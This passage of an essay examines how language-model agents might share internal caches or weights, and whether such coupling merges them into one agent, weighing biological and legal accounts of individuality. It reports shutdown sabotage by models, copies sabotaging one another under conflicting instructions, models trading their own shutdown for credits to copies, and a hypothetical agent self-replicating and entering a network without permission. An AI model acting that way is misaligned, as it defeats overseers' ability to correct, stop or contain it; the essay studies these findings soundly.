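where *S* is the size of the payload and *B* the bandwidth. At one gigabit per second, the 737-megabyte cache would take about six seconds to arrive. A fast chip might read the original code in less than a second, so it would be quicker to send the code. At 100 gigabits per second the transfer would take 0.06 seconds, and between two agents on the same chip it might take almost no time.

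### Cache-to-Cache: translating between models

This limit on what a cache adds applies when the receiver can repeat the sender's computation. A weaker model might have all the text and still miss what a stronger model worked out from it. The stronger model's cache could then be useful, but the weaker model may not be able to read it.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a neural network to translate. Both models first read the same prompt. The network then projects the sender's cache into the receiver's format and combines it with the receiver's own cache. In outline, for each layer *l*,

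*C′<sub>R</sub>*<sup>(*l*)</sup> = *C<sub>R</sub>*<sup>(*l*)</sup> + *g*<sup>(*l*)</sup> · *P*<sup>(*l*)</sup>(*C<sub>S</sub>*, *C<sub>R</sub>*)

where *C<sub>S</sub>* and *C<sub>R</sub>* are the two caches, *P* is the trained projection and *g* is a gate. Training sets the gate near zero for layers that don't benefit. The receiver then writes its answer from the modified cache.

Fu and colleagues report that average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2 percent higher than that of the individual models and about 3.1 to 5.4 percent higher than with text messages. They also report that answers came 2.5 times as fast on average.

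Chen and colleagues had less success with Cache-to-Cache. When Qwen3-4B sent its cache to Qwen3-8B, the receiver scored higher than it had alone on two of six benchmarks and lower on the other four. When only the sender had seen the question, the receiver solved between 0 and 3 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems across six pairs of models. Fu and colleagues had not designed their system for that case, but it is the one the three agents with the family records face, because each has read something the others haven't. Cache-to-Cache improves the receiver's understanding of a text it already has, but is much less suited to giving it new information.

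### A shared pool of caches

Translating between pairs of models also scales poorly. Each direction needs its own translator, so *n* different models need *n*(*n* − 1) of them, or 90 for ten models. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, tried to avoid this with a shared pool of internal states. Each agent publishes its cache to the pool once, and a receiver reads from the whole pool through a single small adapter.

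Deng and colleagues tested the idea on short passages, each with a question. The sender, a small Qwen2.5 model, read the full passage. The receiver, usually a copy of the sender, read the passage with the answer blanked out. Without help from the sender, the receiver answered 18% of the questions correctly, which they call the floor. When it read the full passage itself, it answered 66.5% correctly, which is the ceiling.

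The receiver did well when it kept its own cache and could also attend to the sender's. It scored 0.555 with no training and 0.695 after Deng and colleagues trained small adapters on its queries, keys and values. With only 200 questions, the difference between 0.695 and the ceiling could easily be due to chance, so Deng and colleagues claim only that the added cache matches the ceiling.

Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's correct keys with the most similar ones from a collection of 6,000 keys that the same model had produced on other texts. The score fell to 0.000, lower than when the receiver had no help.

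The attention formula suggests why:

Attention(*q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*qK*<sup>T</sup>/√*d*) *V*

Here *d* is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns scores into weights. Each score *s<sub>i</sub>* gets the weight *e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup>* divided by the sum of all such terms. Suppose there are only two keys, and the key for "daughter" gets a score of 4.0 and the key for "mother" 3.5. The weights are then 62 and 38 percent. If a similar key replaces the first one but gets a score of 3.0, the weights become 38 and 62 percent, and the average is mostly "mother". Errors like this can occur at every layer.

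Adding keys is safer because it doesn't change the old scores. A new key with a score of 6.0 would take 82 percent of the weight, while "daughter" and "mother" would get 11 and 7 percent, still in the same ratio to each other. A new key with a score of zero would take about 1 percent. The receiver can therefore use a relevant entry from the sender and largely ignore an irrelevant one.

Hidden states, or activations, enter the computation earlier. A layer normalises the incoming state *h*, computes something from it and adds the result back, so that *h* becomes *h* + *f*(LN(*h*)), where LN is the normalisation. If the software overwrites *h* with the sender's version, the receiver's own layers compute the later keys and values from it. Deng and colleagues found that small errors pass through this route without much harm. Activations remained usable at a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the correct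 ones, while keys already failed at about 0.995. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.)

When they overwrote the receiver's activations at the blanked-out answer, the receiver scored 0.567, against a floor of 0.20 and a ceiling of 0.742 in this version of the test. They report the score as 0.742 and say it reaches the ceiling, but that figure counts only the 89 of 120 questions that the receiver could answer from the full passage, for which the ceiling is 1 by definition. On the same narrower measure, adding a blend of three senders' activations scored at most 0.438, so replacing activations does seem to work better than adding to them. Based on these results, they propose the rule "augment the cache, replace the activation" and disagree with the view that developers can choose the payload and the fusion method separately.

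Comparing 0.000 with 0.695 overstates the case against replacing a cache, because the substituted keys came from the wrong texts, whereas the added cache came from the right one. When Deng and colleagues put the receiver's own correct keys back, its score returned to 0.665. The experiment therefore shows that keys have to be almost exactly right, but not that a receiver would fail with the correct cache from a copy of itself. The same thing happened in seven models from three families. Deng and colleagues also tried constructing suitable keys with several methods, including regression and small neural networks, but none scored above 0.20.

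Deng and colleagues emphasise a practical limit of the activation result. They specified exactly where the missing answer belonged and tried several layers to find one that worked well. An agent that needs a fact from another agent would rarely have either piece of information.

The pool worked less well as it grew. It held up to eight caches, only one of them from the passage with the answer. With the trained adapter, the receiver scored 0.785 with one cache, 0.550 with four and 0.395 with eight. Without training, its score fell from 0.555 to 0.070. The decline is probably partly because each extra cache adds keys that take some of the attention weight. Even the trained receiver's 0.395 overstates what it got from the pool, since it scored about 0.23 when none of the eight caches contained the answer.

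Deng and colleagues count the translators a pool would make unnecessary, but they don't measure its effect on speed, bandwidth or memory. They ran each experiment once and describe the pool as a retrieval test, not a working team of agents.

### How similar the models have to be

Nothing makes two separately trained models represent the same thing with the same numbers. Shuffling the 4,096 dimensions of a model's hidden states and rearranging its weights to match would leave its answers unchanged, but another model could not use the shuffled states.

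Fairly small differences between sender and receiver stopped Deng and colleagues' pool from working. They kept the adapter they had trained on copies and changed the sender. When the sender was a version of the model tuned to follow instructions, its cache had a cosine similarity of 0.9994 to the receiver's, and the receiver still scored 0.550 in a pool of four. With a version tuned for code (similarity 0.9933) it scored 0.130, and with one tuned for mathematics (0.9810) it scored 0.100, both below the floor. With GPT-Neo, a model from a different family, the best score was 0.080, and the receiver did equally well when the sender had not seen the answer.

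Three other papers from 2026 report success between different models, two of them across families.

| Study | Sender and receiver | What the receiver had read | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-Neo-1.3B to Qwen2.5-1.5B | The passage without the answer | Projection fitted on 40 examples, adapters trained on 200 | 0.080, with a control of 0.085 |
| Chen and colleagues (dense alignment) | Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B | The whole question | 32,000 steps | 90.4% on school mathematics; 72.3% with text |
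| Liu and colleagues (XKV) | Six pairings of small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models | The question and part of the evidence | A translator for each pair | Average score 52.5; 49.1 with text |
| Khare (interpolation) | Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | The same prompt | None | 86.6% on a science test; 83.8% with text |

Khare's method, CacheFuse, is the simplest. Both models read the prompt, and the software takes a weighted average of their caches:

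*C*<sub>fused</sub> = *θC<sub>S</sub>* + (1 − *θ*)*C<sub>R</sub>*

This works only if the caches have the same shape, as those of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B do, so it doesn't show that models from different families can share caches. On the science test in the table, the smaller model scored 78.0 percent alone and 86.6 percent with an even mixture, slightly more than the larger model's 85.0 percent. The first word of an answer arrived up to 12.2 times as fast as with text messages, but on the same test questions the complete answer arrived only about 1.5 times as fast.

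The results depended heavily on which model sent its cache. On another science test, Khare replaced the smaller model's whole cache with the larger model's, and the smaller model still scored 83.5 percent. When the larger model received the smaller model's cache, it scored 39.2 percent. With a smaller pair of Qwen3 models, replacement in either direction reduced the receiver to about the level of guessing. The 83.5 percent is an exception to Deng and colleagues' rule, but both of Khare's models had read the same text, so the substituted cache came from the right passage. The receiver also gained little when the sender was the weaker model. In that direction, text messages did better than the mixture on all four tests with the larger pair of models, but worse on all four with the smaller pair.

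XKV, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, deals with the harder case in which each model has only part of the evidence. The translator condenses both caches into a small joint memory, with one entry for each of the receiver's layers. Each position in the receiver's cache then retrieves its own correction from that memory:

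*C′<sub>R</sub>* = *C<sub>R</sub>* + Δ*C<sub>R</sub>*, where Δ*C<sub>R</sub>* = *F<sub>θ</sub>*(*C<sub>S</sub>*, *C<sub>R</sub>*)

Here *F<sub>θ</sub>* is the translator. It takes both caches as input, so its output can depend on what the receiver already has. Over all nine pairings, including three of a model with its own copy, XKV took an average of 168 milliseconds per question, while exchanging text took 1,140. Its accuracy advantage was less consistent, and when Llama sent to Gemma, text scored 44.3 and XKV 43.0. The largest model had only three billion parameters, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

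Chen and colleagues trained much more extensively. The software first removes the position information that a model mixes into its keys, since the receiver will need the entries at different positions. It pairs layers at similar depths, and a separate small network translates each group of keys or values, for example

*K′<sub>R</sub>* = *γ* · *T*(*K<sub>S</sub>*)

where *T* is the network and *γ* is a learned weight between 0 and 1. The software then inserts the receiver's position information. For 30,000 steps, Chen and colleagues trained these networks to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text. They then trained them for another 2,000 steps to help the receiver write correct solutions.

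Chen and colleagues' results probably differ from those of Deng and colleagues mainly because of the amount of training. Deng and colleagues fitted their translation between model families on 40 passages. By the dimensions in the paper, Chen and colleagues' networks have about 300 million parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as Deng and colleagues' adapters. The tasks also differ. A receiver that can see a mathematics problem may benefit from a rough translation of the sender's cache, but one that needs a missing name has to recover that exact name. Shared input cannot fully explain Chen and colleagues' results, however, because between Qwen3 models their receivers solved 82 to 91 percent of the school mathematics problems without seeing the questions. Running their networks on Deng and colleagues' blanked-out passages would help explain the difference.

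Training also makes the gains over text harder to judge, because Chen and colleagues trained their networks on the same kinds of mathematics and science questions that showed the largest gains, while the models that exchanged text had no such training. On three other benchmarks, the Mistral-to-Qwen channel did worse than text when the receiver could not see the question.

The same problem affects Chen and colleagues' most striking result. Two agents each read one document needed to answer a question, and a third answered it from their caches. With Qwen3-8B as sender and Qwen3-4B as receiver, 56.0 percent of the receiver's answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 35.9 percent for a single Qwen3-4B that received all the documents as text. But the cache channel had been trained on about 20,000 questions of this type, and the single model had none of that training, so the gap does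 not establish that a cache carries more than the text it came from. The channel may have learned how to find and phrase the answers as well as how to pass on the documents. Accuracy alone also cannot show whether receivers use the content of a cache at all.

Chen and colleagues' system still needs new training for each new pair of models, and they have tested it with at most three agents. For now, latent channels are most practical between copies of the same model or very closely related models. Text remains the easier choice for a team of models from different developers.

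### Use in deployed systems

Deployed agents appear to communicate in text. Liu and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that deployed teams of agents coordinate exclusively through natural language, and in October Deng and colleagues wrote the same of every deployed system of this kind. Both mention this in passing and neither surveys products, so a company could be using a latent channel internally without their knowing. Companies do reuse caches within a single model to save computation, but in Liu's terms that is not a message between agents.

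Limited access and extra engineering work give developers reasons to delay adopting latent channels. A latent channel requires access to both models' internal states, which developers have for open-weight models but not for models available only through a company's text interface. The software must also keep track of model versions, layers and token positions, since a cache of the right shape can still have the wrong meaning. When something goes wrong, people can read a text message, but they would need special tools to interpret a cache.

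## The case that richer coupling makes many agents one

Latent channels, which are rare outside research, can give one agent another's full cache. The receiving agent then starts from the other's working memory, rather than learning only what the other decided to report in a message. At some point, it may be a mistake to keep counting them as two agents. The biologist Michael Levin has made a detailed case for this kind of merging, using the cells of a body as his example.

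### Cells with a shared interior

A cell detects many events around it when chemicals activate receptors on its surface. Many cells also have gap junctions, channels that directly connect the insides of neighboring cells. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) argues that these channels let cells "share the same data and access the same memories", and that this sharing binds them into a larger individual.

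The argument depends on a difference between the two kinds of signal, which Levin explains in a later paper, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*. A chemical that arrives at a receptor has clearly come from outside, so the cell can respond to it or ignore it. If damage makes one cell's calcium level spike and the calcium spreads through a gap junction, the neighbour's level spikes too, and there are "no metadata on that signal marking its origin". Levin describes the result as a kind of false memory for the neighbour, but it is a true one for the network, since the damage did happen to part of the group. As more of these traces mix, it becomes harder for any cell to keep a separate history.

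Levin defines a self as the set of parts that work together towards the same goals, such as a limb of the right length. No single cell represents the length of a limb, so only connected cells can pursue that goal. In his account, a cooperating body cell is as selfish as a cancer cell, but the self it serves extends as far as information passes between the cells. Queller and Strassmann treat cooperation as the mark of an organism and look to kinship or mutual dependence to explain it, whereas Levin expects it to follow from the coupling.

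Cancer offers a test because experimenters can cut the coupling between cells without changing their genes. Levin reports that plastic barriers between cells induce tumours while the same plastic in powdered form does not, which suggests that the separation causes the tumours. Drugs that block gap junctions also induce tumours. In genetically normal tadpoles, changing the voltage of one group of cells was enough to make pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer. The cells were as closely related as before, so a loss of kinship cannot explain why they stopped cooperating. It is less clear which part of the coupling matters, because a barrier blocks ordinary chemical signals as well as gap junctions, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of signals arriving without a mark of their origin.

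People are collectives of cells too, as Levin points out in *Bioelectric networks* (2023), and their goals and memories belong to the whole person. Many parts can evidently become one agent, but people still dispute whether coupling is enough to make that happen.

### When a copy receives another's cache

A text message resembles the chemical at the cell's surface. The receiver can recognize it as a message, usually with the sender's name, and can doubt it or ask for evidence. A shared cache is more like a gap junction. Suppose two of the agents repairing the family records are copies, and the software places the first one's full cache in front of the second one's, as LatentMAS does. The attention formula does not depend on which agent computed a key, so the second agent continues as if it had read the intake code itself.

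Engineers have found it convenient to let agents reuse a cache regardless of which agent produced it. In *LOCAL* (2026), a system for running and updating agents on a single device, two agents can share cache entries if they have the same text, context and model version. The software records the producer's identity separately. The parallel with gap junctions isn't exact, however, because a full cache includes the sender's instructions along with its findings, and an agent's role can still be recovered from its hidden states. The content may therefore reveal its origin even without a label.

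*Where is the Mind?* (2026) bears on how many agents there are after such a transfer, because it considers what the individual in a language model would be. It finds the "virtual instance", the processing that belongs to a single conversation, more promising than the hardware. One server typically handles many conversations at once, and a conversation can move between servers. If the software moves the cache too, the internal states continue without interruption. More often the new server rebuilds an extremely similar cache from the transcript.

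If an individual can move with its cache, the first agent may have moved into the second. If the first agent then stops, it seems most natural to describe the result as a single agent with a longer context, which now includes some work on the search code. If it keeps running, there seem to be two agents that share part of their past and will drift apart as they read different things. The case for a merger is stronger if the software exchanges their caches after every step, because then neither has time to build up a history the other lacks.

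Even then, the merged cache would differ from that of one agent that had read everything. The second agent computed its keys and values for the search code before it could read the intake code, so they don't reflect the mismatch between "daughter" and "child". The agent can draw on both only in the words it writes after the merger. To get the same cache as one agent that had read everything, the software would have to run the search code through the model again.

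*Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of such a merger. Two "thinkers" each receive half of a problem that can be solved only with both halves. The software merges their caches, and a third model answers from the result. If the answer is right, it would be odd to credit it to either thinker, since the facts it depends on first came together in the merged cache. That cache could be described as the memory of a new agent, or as two sets of notes that the third model read. A correct answer can show that information from both halves reached the third model, but it would be consistent with either description.

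### Averaging what copies have learned

Copies can share their weights as well as their caches. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes weight sharing in the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). Hinton thinks that knowledge in analog computers could depend on the quirks of one piece of hardware. Another machine could then acquire it only by imitating the first one's outputs, which is "slow and painful". Identical digital agents can share knowledge faster, because thousands of them can study thousands of different datasets and then average what they have learned.

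Each of *N* copies works out how its own data would change a weight *w*, and all of them adopt the average change:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* + (Δ*w*<sub>1</sub> + Δ*w*<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ*w<sub>N</sub>*)/*N*

Suppose two copies of a model both have a weight of 0.50, and training on separate data would raise it by 0.20 in one copy and lower it by 0.10 in the other. If the changes are averaged, both copies end up with 0.55. Each copy's weight now reflects data it never read, and neither has the value that training on its own data alone would have produced. Unlike people, who can keep their separate views after a disagreement, the copies share one set of weights after averaging.

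In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits. At 17 bits per token, that equals about 590 million messages of 100 tokens each. But this is only the capacity of the exchange. A copy computes its update from what it has read, so the update can't carry a trillion bits of information from the text until the copy has read about 59 billion tokens. The larger benefit is that the other copies don't have to study the same material.

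Weight averaging is the most extreme form of shared state, because it changes the part of a model that otherwise stays fixed while an agent works. Developers routinely train large models by running copies on many chips and averaging their updates, and hardly anyone describes this as many learners teaching one another. But averaging alone would not make the agents working on the broken program into one agent, because they would still have separate caches and tasks. If the software also merged the caches, and the agents had the same scaffolding, no difference between them would remain.

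### A measure of individuality

Real agents will usually share only part of their state, so it would help to have a measure that comes in degrees. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose one that doesn't rely on membranes or other physical boundaries. In their account, an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. They divide the world into a system *S* and its environment *E*, and measure how well the system's present state predicts its next one:

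*A*\* = *I*(*S*<sub>*n*+1</sub>; *S<sub>n</sub>*) = *H*(*S*<sub>*n*+1</sub>) − *H*(*S*<sub>*n*+1</sub> | *S<sub>n</sub>*)

The first *H* is the uncertainty about the next state, in bits, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the present state is known. A companion measure, *nC* = *I*(*S*<sub>*n*+1</sub>; *E<sub>n</sub>* | *S<sub>n</sub>*), is the additional information the environment provides about the next state. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses this idea to define an individual as something that predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and whose prediction gets worse if anything is added to it.

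If two bits each start as 0 or 1 at random and never change, each bit's current value perfectly predicts its next one, so each bit scores 1. The pair scores 2, which is no more than the sum.

Now suppose the bits swap values at every step. Someone who knows only the first bit can only guess its next value, because that will be the second bit's current value. Each bit therefore scores 0 on its own, and the other bit, which is its environment, provides the missing 1 bit of information. Someone who knows both bits can predict both, so the pair still scores 2.

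| What the bits do | Each bit alone | The pair | Pair minus the sum of its parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their own values | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Swap values | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hold the same value and keep it | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The first two rows are extreme cases of a model that Krakauer and colleagues work through themselves. It has two units with values of +1 or −1. If we leave out two of its terms, a unit's chance of being +1 at the next step is

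*P*(+1) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−2(*αs* + *βe*)</sup>)

where *s* is the unit's present value and *e* is the other unit's. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 0, a unit keeps its value 98.2 percent of the time, and if both values are equally common it scores 0.87 bits. If *β* is large and *α* is zero for both units, they swap almost every time.

The swapping bits are inseparable because the channel between them is as large as they are. Suppose instead that each agent has *n* bits and that they swap only *k* of these at each step. Each agent alone then predicts *n* − *k* bits of its next state, while the pair predicts all 2*n*. The pair's surplus is 2*k* bits, or *k*/*n* of the total. A one-bit channel makes that share 100 percent for one-bit agents but only 0.1 percent for thousand-bit agents, so it would be unreasonable to call the larger agents one individual.

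Language-model agents keep a copy of what they send, so the formula fits them only roughly, but the ratio is still informative. A 100-token message adds about 2 percent to a context of 5,000 tokens, but 50 percent to a context of 200.

A copy can rebuild a cache from the full transcript, so copies could merge through text alone if their messages were long enough compared with their contexts. Han and Zhang's blackboard agents came close, since they had no private memory and shared almost everything except their roles. This gives us reason to doubt that latent channels have a special power to merge agents.

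Adding parts to a system never lowers *A*\*, so the measure can't locate a boundary without a penalty for size, as Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge. (Subtracting the parts' scores, as in the table, is a simple alternative.) The result also depends on how often one observes the system. After two swaps each bit has its original value back, so an observer who checked only every second step would see no interaction between the bits. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, warns that the choice of time scale is critical.

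Copies that merge their caches after every step look most like the third row of the table. Each copy can predict its own future, and the pair can't predict anything more, so the pair doesn't meet the definition. Levin describes a similar limit, writing that too much sharing produces a "homogenous soup" whose parts no longer differ enough. So while some coupling can build a larger individual, too much can leave two copies of the same one.

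*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) measures how separate two exact copies are under interventions, because nothing in their contents tells them apart. An experimenter could alter one entry in one agent's cache and see whether the other agent changes too. If it does, they are coupled; otherwise, they are two agents that happen to match. The answer can still be a matter of degree, because individuals appear, split and merge as one varies the threshold for counting them as separate.

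### Counting agents by beliefs and desires

The law needs to count AI agents because a penalty deters only if it affects the agent that caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet. The copies work with agents from other companies, and they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The original and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues propose counting "coherent bundles of beliefs and desires", where the entities in a bundle act as if they were pursuing one set of goals. Such an agent could include shared memory, a context or a swarm of subagents, as well as a model's weights.

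In their illustration, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, they are two agents, and punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both are content as long as either gets what she wants, the law should treat them as one agent and punish both. Otherwise, Anna could confess to everything while Betty carried on.

Their test gives some support to the view that coupling unites agents. They draw on John Locke's idea that mental states belong to one thinker when they interact with one another, and with no others, in the way mental states characteristically do. After two agents' caches are merged, the first agent's knowledge of the label "daughter" and the second agent's aim of fixing the search code could together produce an edit without any message between the agents. But the contented twins would still count as one agent because of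 what they want, even if they lived on different continents and rarely spoke.

Arbel and colleagues say these bundles are "very difficult" to find in swarms. Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, and behaviour can mislead, since two instances with different goals may act alike and two with the same goal may act differently. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, also find little guidance on when to evaluate an artificial system as one thing or as many.

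Arbel and colleagues cite one experiment on how models treat their copies. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when the prompt said the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the prompt also said the model would never run again, which alone may explain the increase in sabotage.

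Their own proposal is to let AI systems run a new kind of company that owns money and computing power. This avoids having to find the bundles first. Whichever systems controlled the company would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, so the company as a whole should come to behave like one agent.

### Two duellists

Coupling can be just as tight between enemies. In a duel, each fighter's next move depends heavily on the other's last one. A lunge predicts a parry, so adding one fighter's limbs to the system would improve predictions about the other, although Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that adding a second individual's limbs would be unlikely to improve predictions about the first. If each fighter simply copied the other's last move, high or low, the equations would be the same as for the swapping bits, with 0 for each fighter alone and 2 for the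 pair. The measure would give these values even if the fighters were trying to kill each other, because it has no term for goals.

Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found a milder case of the same thing. In the set-up, as described in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), groups of ten agents guessed numbers without seeing one another's guesses and learned only whether the group was too high or too low. In the control groups, the agents' behaviour over time was strongly synergistic, meaning that together they carried information about the future that none of them carried alone, but there was little alignment between them. Agents complemented one another in pursuit of the goal only when Riedl gave them distinct personas and told them to think about what the others might do. The feedback coupled the control agents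 but didn't give them a coordinated purpose.

Levin doesn't treat all tight coupling as merger either. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes some pairings of people and AI systems as "tightly-coupled but still distinctive agencies".

The best reply is that duellists share their movements but not their goals, whereas gap junctions connect the insides of cells. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* argues that coupled cells cannot cheat each other, because the effects of harming a neighbour spread back to the cell that did the harm. Levin suggests letting players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of the temptation to cheat, also merge or split. Once merged, they could no longer cheat each other. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, describes how goals could spread in this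 way. A simple agent acts to reduce its own stress, the gap between its present state and its best one. If its sensors also begin to register another agent's state, the same drive will make it act to reduce the other's stress too. Merging agents' states therefore merges their goals if those goals are part of the shared state.

A language-model agent has some goals from training, which are stored in its weights, and others from instructions, which are in its context. Copies of a model already share the first kind, and sharing a full cache would give them the second. When Anthropic gave copies incompatible instructions in separate contexts, they sabotaged one another's work. If the software had merged their caches, each copy would have had all the instructions. The instructions would still have conflicted, but the copies would tend to resolve the conflict in the same way and would have less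 reason to fight. This argument is weaker for different models, because a cache does not carry any goals that training has put in the sender's weights. It also fails if the agents share only their findings.

An instruction such as "make sure we use your own fix" is harder to merge. Arbel and colleagues call such a goal indexical because it counts as achieved only if the agent itself achieves it. If nothing in the merged cache shows whose instruction it was, "your own" can only refer to whichever agent reads it. But if a name or role remains in the cache, each agent can still tell which fix is its own, and two copies with the same memories could keep competing.

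## The case that shared interests, not bandwidth, make an organism

On the usual biological account, a group becomes an organism when its parts' interests coincide, or when something stops the parts from acting on their differences. Communication helps the parts pursue the interests they have, but more communication doesn't give them new ones. If two copies of an AI agent have all the same memories but each wants its own fix accepted, an evolutionary biologist would look first at what they want.

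### How living groups settle conflicts

*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) reviews the events in which independent individuals became parts of a larger one, as when cells formed bodies and insects formed colonies with a permanent worker caste. Bourke says two parties are in potential conflict when the outcome that would spread the most copies of one party's genes, including copies in relatives, differs from the outcome that would spread the most copies of the other's. The conflict becomes actual when it is expressed physically, for example in a fight.

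How far interests coincide depends on relatedness, *r*, which is 1 between the cells of a clone and 0.5 between a parent and its offspring. By a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection favours a worker that gives up its own offspring to raise siblings if

*r*<sub>siblings</sub> × siblings gained > *r*<sub>offspring</sub> × offspring lost

For a cell in a clone, both values of *r* are 1. For an insect whose mother mated with only one male, both are 0.5 on average. In both cases *r* cancels, and selection favors helping as soon as it adds more siblings than the helper loses in offspring. The biologist Koos Boomsma concludes from this that conflict played very little part in the origin of either bodies or colonies. Bourke accepts the arithmetic but points out that a worker might also take over from the queen. The table gives each party's relatedness to the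 group's next offspring, for species such as termites in which both sexes have two sets of chromosomes.

| | The founder keeps reproducing | One worker takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Any cell in a clone | 1 | 1 |
| The worker that takes over | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The queen | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Another worker | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The cells of a clone have no genetic stake in which of them reproduces. In a family colony, a worker that takes over reproduction halves the genetic stake of the queen and the other workers, which gives the family a reason for conflict.

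Colonies keep such conflicts in check in several ways. Workers stop one another from reproducing. The queen and the adult workers can often control whether a larva grows into a worker or a new queen. In a large colony, any one worker also has little chance of replacing the queen. Bodies need controls too once they grow, because cells mutate as they divide, and a mutated line can spread as a cancer at the body's expense.

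A lack of information can also prevent conflict. If a queen has mated with several males, her workers would spread more of their genes by raising full sisters rather than half-sisters as new queens. According to Bourke, they don't fight over this because they can't tell full sisters from half-sisters. A channel that revealed parentage could make the colony less like an organism. Something similar could happen to the agents repairing the family records if each were told to keep its own workload down and a shared cache showed which jobs the others were avoiding.

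The same signal can also have opposite effects, depending on what the parts stand to gain. *Contextual organismality* (Díaz‐Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues, 2016) compares bacteria that detect crowding through chemicals they release. When crowded, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* builds a biofilm, a dense layer in which neighbouring relatives cooperate more. *Vibrio* bacteria suppress biofilms when crowded, probably because they gain more by dispersing. The level of conflict within a group also changes during its life. When a honeybee colony reproduces, the potential queens fight to the death, and the winner then heads one of the most cooperative groups known.

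### Clones and copies

Relatedness may explain how the first bodies held together. Bodies now have mechanisms that suppress conflict between cells, and the biologist Leo Buss asked how early bodies could have survived long enough to evolve them. *The social organism*, a blog essay that shares its title with Strassmann and Queller's paper, answers that the cells were clones, so there was hardly any conflict to suppress. The essay draws on the theory of Hamilton, who had predicted that clones would show "the highest degree of mutual altruism".

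A cell's genes shape what the cell does, and they also spread through natural selection. A liver cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but its work can still spread its genes because the body's eggs or sperm carry them too. Copies of an AI model look like even better clones than a body's cells, since their weights don't mutate while they work. Those weights shape what each copy does, but one copy's help to another doesn't normally cause anyone to make more copies of the weights. Developers do keep models that perform well, which is a weak form of selection, but it favours copies that help one another only if developers judge them by what they achieve together.

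Agents with identical weights can therefore have the same goals, different goals or opposed ones. When a chess program plays against itself, White and Black have the same weights and exactly opposed aims. Copies of a language model can have different instructions and, as Arbel and colleagues point out, different accumulated memories, which also shape an agent's goals. Anthropic's three copies fought because their instructions clashed.

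Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested whether models treat shared weights as a reason to cooperate. In their simulation, each model had to earn credits to pay its running costs, and the software shut it down if its balance fell below zero. The model chose between packages that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. They varied how they described the other model. In the basic version, the other model would never learn of the choice.

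OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for another model as highly as one for itself when the prompt called that model its "continuation" or "fork", or said that it had different weights but similar goals. Sol valued credits for the remaining counterparts less. This equal treatment of near-duplicates and models with only similar goals is what one would expect if goals matter more than weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly every counterpart as generously as itself, whatever its weights. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to see shut down.

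Neither genes nor goals can explain every result. Sol was often willing to accept its own shutdown if its "continuation" would gain 10,000 credits, but almost never if a "fork" would, even though the prompts described the same duplicate and differed only in that word. Perrault and Wilder warn that framing can greatly change how current models behave, so the experiment is better evidence against a fixed loyalty to copies than for a fixed loyalty to shared goals.

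Shared weights may still help agents coordinate, because an agent can predict a copy more easily than a stranger. When Perrault and Wilder said they would run the test many times and score each model on its average credits, Fable began to favour its own continuation and forks over other models. Sol and GLM 5.3 responded to the same prompt by keeping more for themselves.

Coupling and shared interests can also exist entirely without each other. Like the strawberry plants, copies with one goal and no channel between them neither conflict nor cooperate. Rival trading programs on a fast exchange have opposed interests but are tightly coupled, because they all read the same stream of prices and orders and react to each other within a fraction of a second. When one buys just before a rise, the seller misses the gain. A faster connection would couple them more closely and make them better at exploiting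 one another.

### How much a sender with other interests will reveal

Conflict also limits how much of a channel's capacity the agents can use. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out this limit for what economists call cheap talk, messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check.

Suppose the first agent knows what share of the team's remaining time the intake code needs. Call this share *ω*, and let every value from 0 to 1 be equally likely. The second agent decides how much time, *a*, to spend on it and wants to match the need exactly. The first agent's instructions judge it by the intake code alone, so it always wants *b* more than the need. Both know this, and each loses the square of the distance from its own ideal:

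receiver's loss = (*a* − *ω*)<sup>2</sup>, sender's loss = (*a* − *ω* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>

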